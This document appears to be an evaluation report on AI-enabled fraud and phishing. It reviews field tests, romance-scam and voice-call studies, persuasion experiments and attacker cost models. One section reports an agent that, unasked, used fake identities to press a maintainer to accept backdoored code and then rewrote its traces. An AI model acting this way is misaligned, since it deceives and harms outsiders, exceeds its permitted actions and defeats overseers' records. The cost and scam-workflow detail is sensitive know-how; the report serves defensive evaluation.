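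No published field test appears to have compared tailored emails written by models released in 2025 or 2026 with generic or human-written emails. Ethics and privacy are two reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used public social media posts to tailor emails, had people rate the messages instead of measuring their effect on the people they targeted, which would raise "substantial ethical concerns". Czybik and colleagues used small models partly because the university's privacy requirements ruled out online services. They tried ChatGPT only in a small trial with people who had consented, and found that it wrote better profiles than the small models did.

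As a result, the larger of the two tailored tests used weak models, while the one with stronger models had only about 25 people per group. Neither test shows how well the newest models would do. An evaluator could meet the same privacy requirements by running a much larger open model on local hardware. Repeating the Braunschweig design with such a model, and sending more of the generic emails to staff with public information about them, would show whether models still do worse than a person who spends seven minutes on each email.

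## Testing conversation, voice and agents that deceive unasked

A click records a single decision, often made within seconds. A romance or investment scam depends on many decisions over weeks, such as whether to keep replying, whether to believe the other person's story and whether to send money. Email field tests don't measure whether a model contradicts itself by the third day of a conversation or how well it calms a doubtful victim, and a model could be good at these things but mediocre at writing emails, or the reverse.

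Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, show how workers divide the labor in these scams. They interviewed 145 people from inside Southeast Asian scam compounds, many of them trafficking survivors. Low-level workers contact strangers, drop those who seem poor or skeptical, and befriend the rest over weeks or months. Once a victim trusts them, a senior specialist takes over and extracts the money. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff contacted or befriended victims. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward described daily use of ChatGPT, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies, but none described a scam that a model ran from start to finish.

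A test of a long attack therefore needs to measure three outcomes: trust, compliance (whether the person does what the attacker asks) and the amount of money moved. The evaluator should measure trust several times to see when it grows or breaks. A high result on one outcome does not guarantee a high result on the next, because people can like and trust someone without doing as they ask, and can install an app without being willing to invest in it.

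A grader also has to read the whole conversation rather than one message at a time, because most messages in a romance scam are harmless by themselves. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented week-long scam conversations through three commercial content filters. One filter flagged 97.6 percent of a comparison set of tax scams, but none of the three correctly identified any of the romance scams.

### A week with a model and a person

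Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online, and did not know that one partner was a software agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both partners kept the conversation platonic, followed the same general plan and, on the last day, asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

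The volunteers gave the model a higher overall trust score than the human partner (p = 0.007). About 46 percent installed the app the model recommended and 18 percent installed the human's, or roughly 10 people and 4 (own calculation). Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but with so few people it is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's (own calculation, exact McNemar test).

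The two requests also differed, with the human partner recommending a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. Assigning the apps to the partners at random would have removed this problem. The human baseline was probably weak too, since real scammers have months of practice and often face violence if they miss their targets. The volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the model, so part of its lead may come from spending more time in conversation.

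Another ten people joined the main study but left before the end because they lacked time or interest. In a real scam, the attack fails if the target loses interest. If none of the ten would have installed either app, the rates among everyone who enrolled fall to about 31 percent for the model and 13 percent for the human (own calculation). Those who stayed had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The study therefore shows what a model can do with people who keep talking to it, but not how many strangers would keep talking.

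Another weakness of the design was that the volunteers rated their trust in each partner only once, after the final day. Daily ratings would show when trust developed, but they might make people suspicious. An evaluator could ask a random half of the participants for daily ratings and check whether their compliance differs from that of the other half.

An evaluator using separate groups would need about 40 people in each to detect a difference between 46 and 18 percent (own calculation, using the formula given earlier), and each person would need a week of supervision. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for distress, scanned the chats for worrying words, reviewed them twice a day and told everyone the truth at the end. They recorded no harm, but one volunteer wrote afterward, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". A test that lasted months, as many real scams do, would be hard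 to justify.

### Phone calls

A phone call gives people less time to think than a week of messages, and no written record to check. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built an automated caller from GPT-4 Turbo and commercial speech software for *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant took three calls, and in one of them the caller tried to obtain a fictitious password, social security number or direct phone number for the chief executive.

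Four groups of 60 received increasingly explicit warnings. We calculated the counts for the middle two groups from the published breakdown of failed calls.

| Instructions to participants | Gave up the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not share sensitive information with unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 (38%) |
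| The same, and the company has already suffered attacks by phone | 20 (33%) |

Warnings probably helped a lot, although the researchers tested the groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. Across all four groups, 61 percent of people gave up the phone number, compared with 50 percent for the social security number and 44 percent for the password (own calculation).

These rates are a poor guide to real calls. The participants had no money or job at risk, and they may have thought that a good secretary should be helpful. Figueiredo and colleagues also didn't test human callers, so we can't tell whether the system was better or worse than an ordinary phone scammer. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones might do much better.

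Longer calls succeeded less often. Figueiredo and colleagues call this effect slight, but their figure is for each additional second, and over half a minute the odds of success roughly halve (own calculation). They suggest that a longer call gives people more chances to notice something wrong. Failed calls may also have lasted longer because the system was designed to hang up once it had the information, while reluctant people kept it on the line. Recording when the caller first asks for the information and when the person first expresses doubt would help separate the two explanations.

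Of the 116 people who did not give up the information, 48 did not refuse either. For example, they offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for an email. A real attacker could try again the next day, so an evaluator should record these cases separately instead of counting them as failed attacks.

### Models against expert persuaders

The best evidence on conversation comes from research on honest persuasion, in which a model argues for a political position or a real charity. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

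| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 | 6.7–9.7 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1–7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3–7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1–6.1 |

This is a much stronger human baseline than any in the phishing studies. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

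Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' deficit to the AI, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. But the debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the rest of the change came from the AI scoring lower (own calculation).

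Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked better. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and models, those that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

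An earlier study by some of the same researchers also suggests that information makes models persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. The most effective instructions told the model to emphasize facts and evidence, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

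The earlier study compared models and techniques with each other, so it could show what makes one model more persuasive than another but not whether any of them could persuade better than a skilled person. The later study compared models with skilled people but tested only six models.

However, instructing a model to provide information does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first experiment, the instructions reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but slightly raised the effects of the other three models. An evaluator who gives every model the same instructions may therefore underestimate how persuasive some of them are, and should try several approaches with each model before the main test.

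### From opinions to money

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to fraud because it measured how much money people gave. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Compared with a conversation about something else, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The finding that AI was more than three times as effective compares these increases, not the total amounts given. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The model's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage if they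 were more used to speaking than typing.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. This decline matters little for a fraud that takes the money during the conversation. A scam that lasts for months would have to keep renewing the effect, and these experiments did not test whether a model could do that.

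### Whether honest persuasion predicts fraud

Fraud and fundraising require many of the same skills, such as holding a person's attention, answering objections and asking for money at the right moment. Participants in the persuasion experiments were bad at noticing false statements. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If people rarely notice false claims about public policy, they may also miss false claims about an investment.

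But giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than giving away savings, and people already know Save the Children. The participants also had little reason to suspect a trick. In the phone experiment, the success rate fell by more than half as the warnings became more explicit, and persuasion studies have no equivalent of those warnings. Scammers, however, drop skeptical people early, so a model that fails with an average participant might still succeed with the people they keep.

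Fraud may also work differently from political persuasion. The model in the week-long study sent messages of only 10 to 30 words, often after a delay of several minutes, so it could not have won trust by giving people a lot of facts. Volunteers praised it for listening. Tailoring probably raised click rates in the Braunschweig phishing test, although it added almost nothing to political arguments. A personal detail can make a stranger's email look genuine even though it does little to show that a policy is right.

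On balance, a high persuasion score is a good reason to test a model for fraud, but a low score doesn't justify skipping the test. None of these studies tested the same models for both persuasion and fraud. An evaluator could do so with several models, using a harmless request like the app installation as the fraud outcome, and compare the models' rankings on the two tests, as with cheap tests and field tests.

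A test can measure whether people hand over money without causing them real losses. The evaluator could give participants a bonus, have the model ask for part of it under a pretext, and at the debriefing return whatever they sent. A bonus of £20 would be more realistic than £1, though people treat money they have just been given differently from their savings.

### Agents that deceive without being asked

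In all these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade or deceive. In July 2026, AI agents deceived people during a test unrelated to social engineering. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated computer networks. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

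In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When the maintainer challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also wrote to one maintainer in Danish to seem more convincing, according to SAN's *What is ‘Social Engineering?’*. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

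AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Not all of them involved deceiving people.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages, the split of the 10 runs between the models and the last row are this report's own calculations. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the 21 percent does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this starting from nothing. The 44 clean runs from the other five models do not show that those models are safe, because even if all five had the same underlying rate, it could be as high as about 7 percent (own calculation, 95 percent upper limit).

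Several faults in the test contributed to this behavior. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, questioned the idea that the models "went rogue", comparing the set-up to a zoo that leaves its enclosures open with no keepers in sight. His criticism is fair, but it does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself judged that the model had shown severe overreach and dishonesty.

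The agent may have thought that the maintainers were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by repeating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. In September 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

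### How this differs from misuse by a person

When a criminal uses a model for fraud, the harmful intention comes from the criminal, and a safeguard can check the request for it. Here the user asked the agent to solve a legitimate challenge, and the deception appeared only in the steps the agent chose. A filter that checked only the user's instructions would have found nothing about deceiving a maintainer.

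Cost also doesn't restrain an agent the way it restrains a fraudster, who gives up on a target who is not worth the effort. The Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours on a project that offered no profit, because the project seemed to be a way to finish its task. A fall in the cost of fraud would give no warning of this behavior, so evaluators have to measure it separately. Unlike a capability evaluation, this test measures what a model does by default, as the share of ordinary runs in which an agent deceives someone without being asked.

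Evaluators do have one advantage. They rarely see a criminal's preparations, but they can record everything their own agent does.

### What an evaluator should log

AISI discovered the incident on July 28, three days after the behavior began, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. But it found the problem through general security monitoring, which might have missed a less conspicuous connection. The following records would have exposed the deception more directly.

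| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every message or file sent to an outside person, and the name the agent used | Deception that a score for solving the task would hide |
| Every account the agent created or controlled | Several apparent supporters who are really one agent |
| Copies of its posts and code, stored where it can't alter them | Later attempts to rewrite what happened |
| Its written reasoning and commands, with times | Whether it treated the people as real before it acted |
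| Every outside network connection | Attempts to get around restrictions |
| Accounts, notes and files left behind after each run | One run influencing another |
| The exact instructions, active filters and a check that the task is solvable | Faults in the test that may have encouraged the behavior |
| How each person responded | How close the attempt came to success |

If an evaluator discounted every case in which the agent's written reasoning claimed that its target was simulated, many of the attacks would disappear from the results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The evaluator can report the agent's stated belief alongside the action and check whether anything in the test supported that belief.

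Logs alone would not have protected the maintainer. AISI is tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. The safest way to test social engineering is to block every message to an outsider and have a simulated person answer instead. This makes the test less realistic, but it can still show whether the agent will lie to get past someone. Running the same task with and without an explicit ban on deceiving people would then show how much deception the ban prevents.

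## Working out what an attack costs

To find out which attacks a new model makes worthwhile for a fraudster, an evaluator has to estimate what each attack costs. The estimate for a single tailored email can range from a fifth of a cent to more than $4, depending on who writes the email and which expenses the evaluator counts.

### The items on the bill

An attacker has six kinds of cost. Model use means fees to a provider, or the cost of hardware to run a model privately. Research on the target covers searching the web and turning the results into usable facts. Labour is the time people spend writing, checking or supervising. Sending infrastructure includes domain names and mail servers. Tool building is the programming done before the first message is sent. Turning a click into money includes trying stolen passwords, moving the proceeds and paying whoever helps to hide them.

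An attacker pays once to build a tool, however many emails it writes. Spending on models, research and sending rises with the number of messages, while the work of turning clicks into money rises with the number of clicks. The three main published figures for automated tailored emails cover different parts of the total cost.

| Cost item | *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
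|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | Writing the text | All steps | All steps |
| Research on the target | Only analysis of posts already collected | Web searches and computing | Model fees |
| Labour | None | None | One minute per email, in the profit model only |
| Sending | None | None | One cent per email |
| Tool building | None | None | $16,120, in the profit model only |
| Turning a click into money | None | None | None |
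| Cost per email | $0.002–$0.004 | $0.03 | $0.04, or $0.05 with sending |

### Three prices for one email

Czybik and colleagues put the cost of producing 4,010 tailored emails at about $120, or just under three cents each. Web searches cost $20. The other $100 is the estimated cost of renting the graphics processor that ran their models, at $2 an hour for 50.5 hours. Their introduction gives a different total of $150 for 3,310 recipients, or 4.5 cents each (own calculation).

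About two-thirds of the $120 went on research rather than writing (own calculation from the running times). When the Harvard-led team did the work by hand, research took a similar share of their time, 70 percent (own calculation). A model that only writes better emails therefore leaves most of the cost of tailoring unchanged.

The four cents that Heiding and colleagues report covers model fees for research and writing. They add a cent for domain names, because spam filters block domains that send too many emails and attackers have to keep buying new ones.

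The lowest figure, $0.002 to $0.004, comes from *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, in which five language models wrote 17,916 emails using posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. It covers only the cost of writing the text, not of collecting the posts, having a model describe the pictures, or sending the emails.

The figure looks too low even as a price for text. For each email, GPT-4 read about 553 tokens (word fragments) and wrote about 208. At the prices the researchers quote, $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, each email would cost 1.2 cents, about three times the top of their range. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote the shortest emails, would cost 0.8 cents per email at the same prices (own calculations), so the published range would require lower prices than those quoted.

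To test quality, the study had 70 paid volunteers rate either model-written emails or real phishing emails, along with some ordinary business emails. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the model-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The volunteers who saw the model-written emails found the ordinary ones more suspicious, at 3.11. But the ordinary emails were old office mail from the archive of Enron, an American energy company, so outsiders had good reason to find them odd.

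The volunteers also couldn't tell whether the personal details were true. Most of the names, places and organizations in the emails were invented, and typically only one or two details came from the target's posts. The study reports "success rates" of 60 to 94 percent alongside its costs, but the targets never received the emails, so dividing the cost by these rates would not give a cost per successful attack.

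Most of the apparent price drop of more than 90 percent across the three figures comes from leaving out expenses.

### From clicks to profit

Knowing the cost of an email doesn't tell us whether sending it pays. Heiding and colleagues built a simple model of the attacker's accounts to answer that:

profit per email = payoff × click rate × conversion rate − wage × time − fixed cost per email

The payoff is the money from one successful theft, which they set at $136 from industry estimates. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a theft. The wage is what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job, either $34.55 an hour (the American average) or $2.25 (their estimate of the global average). Their printed formula subtracts the fixed cost from the wage cost when it should add the two, but they used the correct version to calculate their results.

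The estimate for fully automated emails uses a click rate of 53.8 percent, one minute of a person's time and a fixed cost of five cents. At a conversion rate of 2.35 percent, each email brings in $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72. At the global wage, the minute costs 3.75 cents, which brings the total cost to 8.75 cents and the profit to $1.63 per email.

The attacker also has to recover the cost of the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours to build, which at $62 an hour comes to $16,120. Dividing this by the profit per email gives the number of people a campaign must reach to break even:

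break-even group size = cost of the tool ÷ profit per email

With the paper's three conversion rates, this formula reproduces the published group sizes of 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860. The paper's discussion section gives 2,859 for the smallest, which doesn't match the inputs. The other rows below are new calculations that use the 10.4 percent click rate from the Braunschweig field test, a tool that costs a tenth as much, or both.

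| Click rate and tool cost | 7.9% of clicks convert | 2.35% convert | 0.6% convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.8%, $16,120 | 2,832 | 9,878 | 45,860 |
| 10.4%, $16,120 | about 16,000 | about 66,000 | Never |
| 53.8%, $1,612 | 283 | 988 | 4,586 |
| 10.4%, $1,612 | about 1,600 | about 6,600 | Never |

The click rate falls by a factor of about five between the first two rows, but the break-even size rises by more than that, because the costs per email stay the same while the revenue shrinks. Heiding and colleagues write that profit scales linearly with the payoff and the conversion rate, but this is true only of revenue. When revenue is close to cost, a small change in either can determine whether the campaign makes money.

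In a fully automated attack, one minute of human checking per email can affect profit more than all the model fees. The table shows "never" for the lowest conversion rate and the Braunschweig click rate because each email brings in about 8.5 cents and costs 8.75. Without that minute of checking, the cost drops to five cents and the campaign breaks even at about 460,000 people. If the person checking earns the American wage, the minute costs 58 cents and the campaign loses money at the middle conversion rate too (own calculations).

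### Cheaper tools

If the tool costs a tenth as much, every break-even size also falls to a tenth, but a campaign that loses money on each email still can't make a profit. A cheaper tool mostly helps small attackers. A campaign that used public information to target the 4,010 TU Braunschweig employees would earn back the cost of a $1,612 tool at the highest conversion rate, but not at the middle one.

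Such a fall is plausible. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), the biggest concerns about misuse include the lower time, effort and cost of writing the code for these attacks and the larger number of people who could then launch them. The original estimate may also be too high for some attackers. Heiding and colleagues value an hour of programming at $62 but an hour of running the campaign at $2.25. A skilled programmer whose only other work paid $2.25 an hour would give up $585 in wages to build the same tool (own calculation). Criminals can also share or sell a tool, which spreads its cost over several campaigns.

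An evaluator can test this item by asking a coding model to build a harmless system of similar complexity, such as one that researches companies and drafts newsletters for them, and recording the hours and fees. This measures the saving without producing a working attack tool.

### What the profit model leaves out

The conversion rate is the weakest input. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate online marketing: 0.6 percent for real estate, 7.9 percent for food and drink, and a median of 2.35 percent across industries. The rate for phishing could be higher, because a person who has fallen for one deception may be easier to deceive again, or lower, because that person may notice the fraud as soon as the page opens.

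*Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 study, tracked visits to phishing pages for a year and counted 4.8 million victims who visited them. At least 7.42 percent of visitors gave away their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. At that rate, which is close to the highest marketing rate, a campaign would break even at about 3,000 people with the Harvard-led click rate and 17,000 with the Braunschweig one (own calculations). But a small number of very successful campaigns accounted for 89 percent of the victims, so a typical campaign probably does much worse than the average. The study also predates automated tailoring, and nobody has shown that people who click on a tailored email convert at the same rate as those who click on a generic one.

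Heiding and colleagues leave out the work that follows a click, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. If each click takes ten minutes of the attacker's time, valued at the global wage, then with the click rate from the Harvard-led study the break-even size rises only from 9,878 to about 11,300 at the middle conversion rate, but from 45,860 to about 108,000 at the lowest (own calculations; the ten minutes are invented). When few clicks convert, the attacker spends most of this time on people who yield nothing, which is the false-positive problem Herley described.

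The estimate for generic email has a more serious fault. Heiding and colleagues find that generic email usually loses money, but they count 15 minutes of labour for every recipient, as if the attacker rewrote the same message each time. If those 15 minutes are spread over 1,000 recipients, the labour costs almost nothing per person, and generic email earns about 36 cents per person at the middle conversion rate and the global wage (own calculation).

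An attacker who can already profit from generic email will build a tailoring tool only if it earns more than the generic email would. With the Braunschweig click rates and the middle conversion rate, tailored email earns about 24 cents per person and generic email about 15. The attacker then needs roughly 167,000 recipients for the extra earnings to cover the tool's $16,120 cost, compared with 66,000 if the attacker would otherwise earn nothing (own calculations).

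Similarly, the human experts sent one email to their whole group, but the profit model counts 30 minutes of their time for each recipient. Divided among the 24 recipients, 30 minutes is little more than a minute each, so the experts' email would have cost about six cents per person, less than the automated one (own calculation). Heiding and colleagues reasonably point out that a single email would not suit a larger and more varied group.

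Even with the full 30 minutes, the paper's inputs put the point where automation overtakes the expert at 15,400 to 16,000 recipients (own calculation), compared with the paper's figure of around 5,000. This is because automation saves only about $1.05 per email at the global wage.

### What a click costs

An evaluator can avoid guessing the payoff and conversion rate by calculating the cost per click, which is the cost per email divided by the click rate. The table shows this cost for Braunschweig employees with public information. It includes one cent per email for domains and treats the cost of writing a generic email as zero, because the same email can go to thousands of people. The human writer's seven minutes are costed at both wages. All the costs per click are original calculations.

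| Email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | $0.01 | 4.9% | $0.20 |
| Tailored, by models | $0.04 | 10.4% | $0.38 |
| Tailored, by a person at the global wage | $0.27 | 24.2% | $1.12 |
| Tailored, by a person at the American wage | $4.04 | 24.2% | $16.67 |

Having models tailor the emails doubled the click rate but quadrupled the cost per email, so each click cost more. This holds even allowing for uncertainty in the click rates, since a click could plausibly have cost $0.12 to $0.34 with generic emails and $0.35 to $0.43 with automated tailored ones (own calculation, 95 percent intervals). An attacker also pays for emails that never arrive, which raises the four costs per click slightly, to $0.21, $0.40, $1.14 and $16.84 (own calculation).

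The assumption about domains matters more, because it affects the cost of sending, which determines how much cheaper generic messages are than tailored ones. Cisco's mass campaign of 2011 cost a fifth of a cent per message. At that sending cost, a click would cost only four cents with generic messages and 31 cents with automated tailored ones, so the ratio would rise from two to nearly eight (own calculation).

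Adding other items changes the automated figure just as much:

- A minute of checking per email raises the cost per click from $0.38 to about $0.75 at the global wage and $5.93 at the American one.
- Building the tool adds about $49 per click if the attacker uses it only for the 330 clicks in Braunschweig.
- Over 100,000 emails, the tool adds about $1.55 per click.

These are original calculations. The same experiment could support any figure between 38 cents and $49 for "the cost of a click" if the person reporting it doesn't list what that cost includes.

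### When tailoring pays

Even if clicks from generic emails are cheaper, tailoring emails can make sense when the attacker can't find more people to email. For example, an attacker who wants to get into one company with 1,000 employees has no one else to email there, so they have to get as many clicks as possible from those 1,000.

With a payoff of $136 and the middle conversion rate, a click is worth about $3.20. The table uses the Braunschweig click rates and leaves out the cost of building tools and checking the automated emails (own calculations).

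| Email to 1,000 people | Clicks | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 49 | $10 | $148 |
| Tailored, by models | 104 | $40 | $292 |
| Tailored, by a person at the global wage | 242 | $273 | $502 |
| Tailored, by a person at the American wage | 242 | $4,041 | A loss of $3,266 |

Having models tailor the emails produces 54 more clicks than generic email and costs $30 more, or about 55 cents per additional click. That is worth paying even at the lowest conversion rate, when a click is worth 82 cents. A human writer paid the global wage does better still, adding clicks beyond what the models achieve at $1.68 each, if the attacker can spare 117 hours. At the American wage, each of those extra clicks costs almost $29 (own calculations).

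Now suppose the attacker has millions of addresses and only $40. Sending generic email to 4,000 people would get about 198 clicks, nearly twice as many as sending tailored email to 1,000 (own calculation). A criminal who imitates a large bank is in roughly this position, while one who has bought a list of wealthy investors is closer to the first case.

Heiding and colleagues rank methods by profit per hour of the attacker's time, which suits an attacker with plenty of recipients. At the global wage and the middle conversion rate, they estimate $98 an hour for automated email and $1.20 for human experts, a ratio of about 80. The same inputs give a profit per recipient of $1.63 for automated email and $0.60 for human experts, a ratio of less than three (own calculations). Both comparisons are correct, so an evaluator has to say whether the attacker is short of time or recipients before choosing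 one.

The cost of a message alone is a poor guide to an attack's profit in either case. In the 1,000-person company, the cheapest message earns less than one that costs 27 times as much. Halving the four-cent cost per message would raise the profit from automated tailoring by only $20, or 7 percent, while a model that matched the human writer's click rate at the same four cents would raise it from $292 to $735 (own calculations). For attacks on a limited group, evaluators should therefore worry more about a rise in success rates than about another fall in token prices.

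### Scoring a model by the costs it cuts

So far the calculations have treated an attack as one email and one click. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed a method in 2025 for attacks with many stages. They borrow the idea from the measurement of inflation. A statistics office tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods, and they suggest tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves. The method has four steps:

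1. Choose a basket of representative attacks. Theirs has seven types, including phishing, and draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the stages that take at least 10 percent of the total resources.
3. Test how far the model reduces the cost of each bottleneck, using the time taken, the success rate, the skill still required and how easily the attacker can repeat the step on new targets.
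4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model. A higher score means a greater potential to make attacks cheaper.

Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The experts gave ranges for the working days and expenses at each stage, assuming a hacker of median skill at Google, and then reviewed each other's estimates. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year. Preparing the malicious file or other means of attack took 36 percent of the resources on average, and researching the target took 19 percent. Delivery, which includes sending a phishing email, took 8 percent.

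These shares limit what a model can save:

remaining cost = sum over all stages of (share of the original cost × fraction of that stage's cost that remains)

If a model cut the cost of both preparation and research by 90 percent, the whole attack would still cost half as much as before (own calculation). An evaluator who tested only those two stages might report a 90 percent saving.

The 13 attacks included sabotage of a power grid and theft from government networks, so their shares don't apply to ordinary fraud. But the same method works for a tailored email, using the times the Harvard-led team measured and the global wage (own calculations).

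| Stage | Cost by hand | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $0.88 | 69% |
| Writing | $0.38 | 30% |
| Sending | $0.01 | 1% |
| Total | $1.27 | 100% |

By the 10 percent rule, research and writing are the bottlenecks. Automating both costs four cents in model fees and cuts the total by 96 percent, to five cents. Sending still costs one cent, which is now 20 percent of the total, so it has become a bottleneck (own calculations). The evaluator has to repeat the second step after every large saving, or the tests will keep measuring stages that no longer limit attackers.

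A cost score also has to account for quality. In Braunschweig, automation cut the cost of a tailored email by 85 percent compared with a human writer at the global wage. But the models' emails drew fewer clicks, so the cost per click fell by only 66 percent (own calculations). Rodriguez and colleagues include the success rate among their measures but give no formula for combining it with the others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports increases in the volume of attacks and in their success separately, which makes it easier to see when one offsets the other.

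The method has not yet produced a cost figure for social engineering. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, none of which involved deceiving a person, and it solved 11. They match potential savings to the stages of each attack but give no monetary amounts. To score a model on phishing, an evaluator would have to replace the hacking challenges with a timed research task, a field test of the emails and a record of every expense in between.

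## Keeping the cost figures comparable over time

To find out whether attacks are getting cheaper, an evaluator has to price the same attacks in the same way every few months, as a statistics office prices the same groceries. The cost of one tailored message would be the simplest figure to track, but it has hardly changed since 2023.

### The floor in message cost

Hazell's messages cost at most a few cents each in 2023, and the automated emails in later studies still cost three or four cents each, even though model prices fell quickly over these years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years. The savings probably went into better messages, since the later tools also researched each person on the web.

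Further cuts in model prices would save little, because model fees make up only four of the 8.75 cents that an automated email costs in Heiding and colleagues' profit model. If those fees fell to a thirteenth of that amount, the email would cost 5.1 cents. A second fall by the same factor would save another 0.3 cents (own calculations).

Other costs have much further to fall:

- **Labour.** At the American wage, a minute of checking costs far more than the model does.
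- **Tool building.** Spread over 10,000 emails, the $16,120 tool brings the total to $1.70 per email. A tool at a tenth of the price would bring it to 25 cents (own calculations).
- **Long conversations.** At 15 minutes a day, a week of chatting takes a person 105 minutes per target, or $3.94 at the global wage (own calculation). Scammers who run several chats at once pay less.
- **Conversion to money.** None of the three published cost estimates for tailored email includes this work.

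A series that follows only the message would miss a collapse in any of these.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

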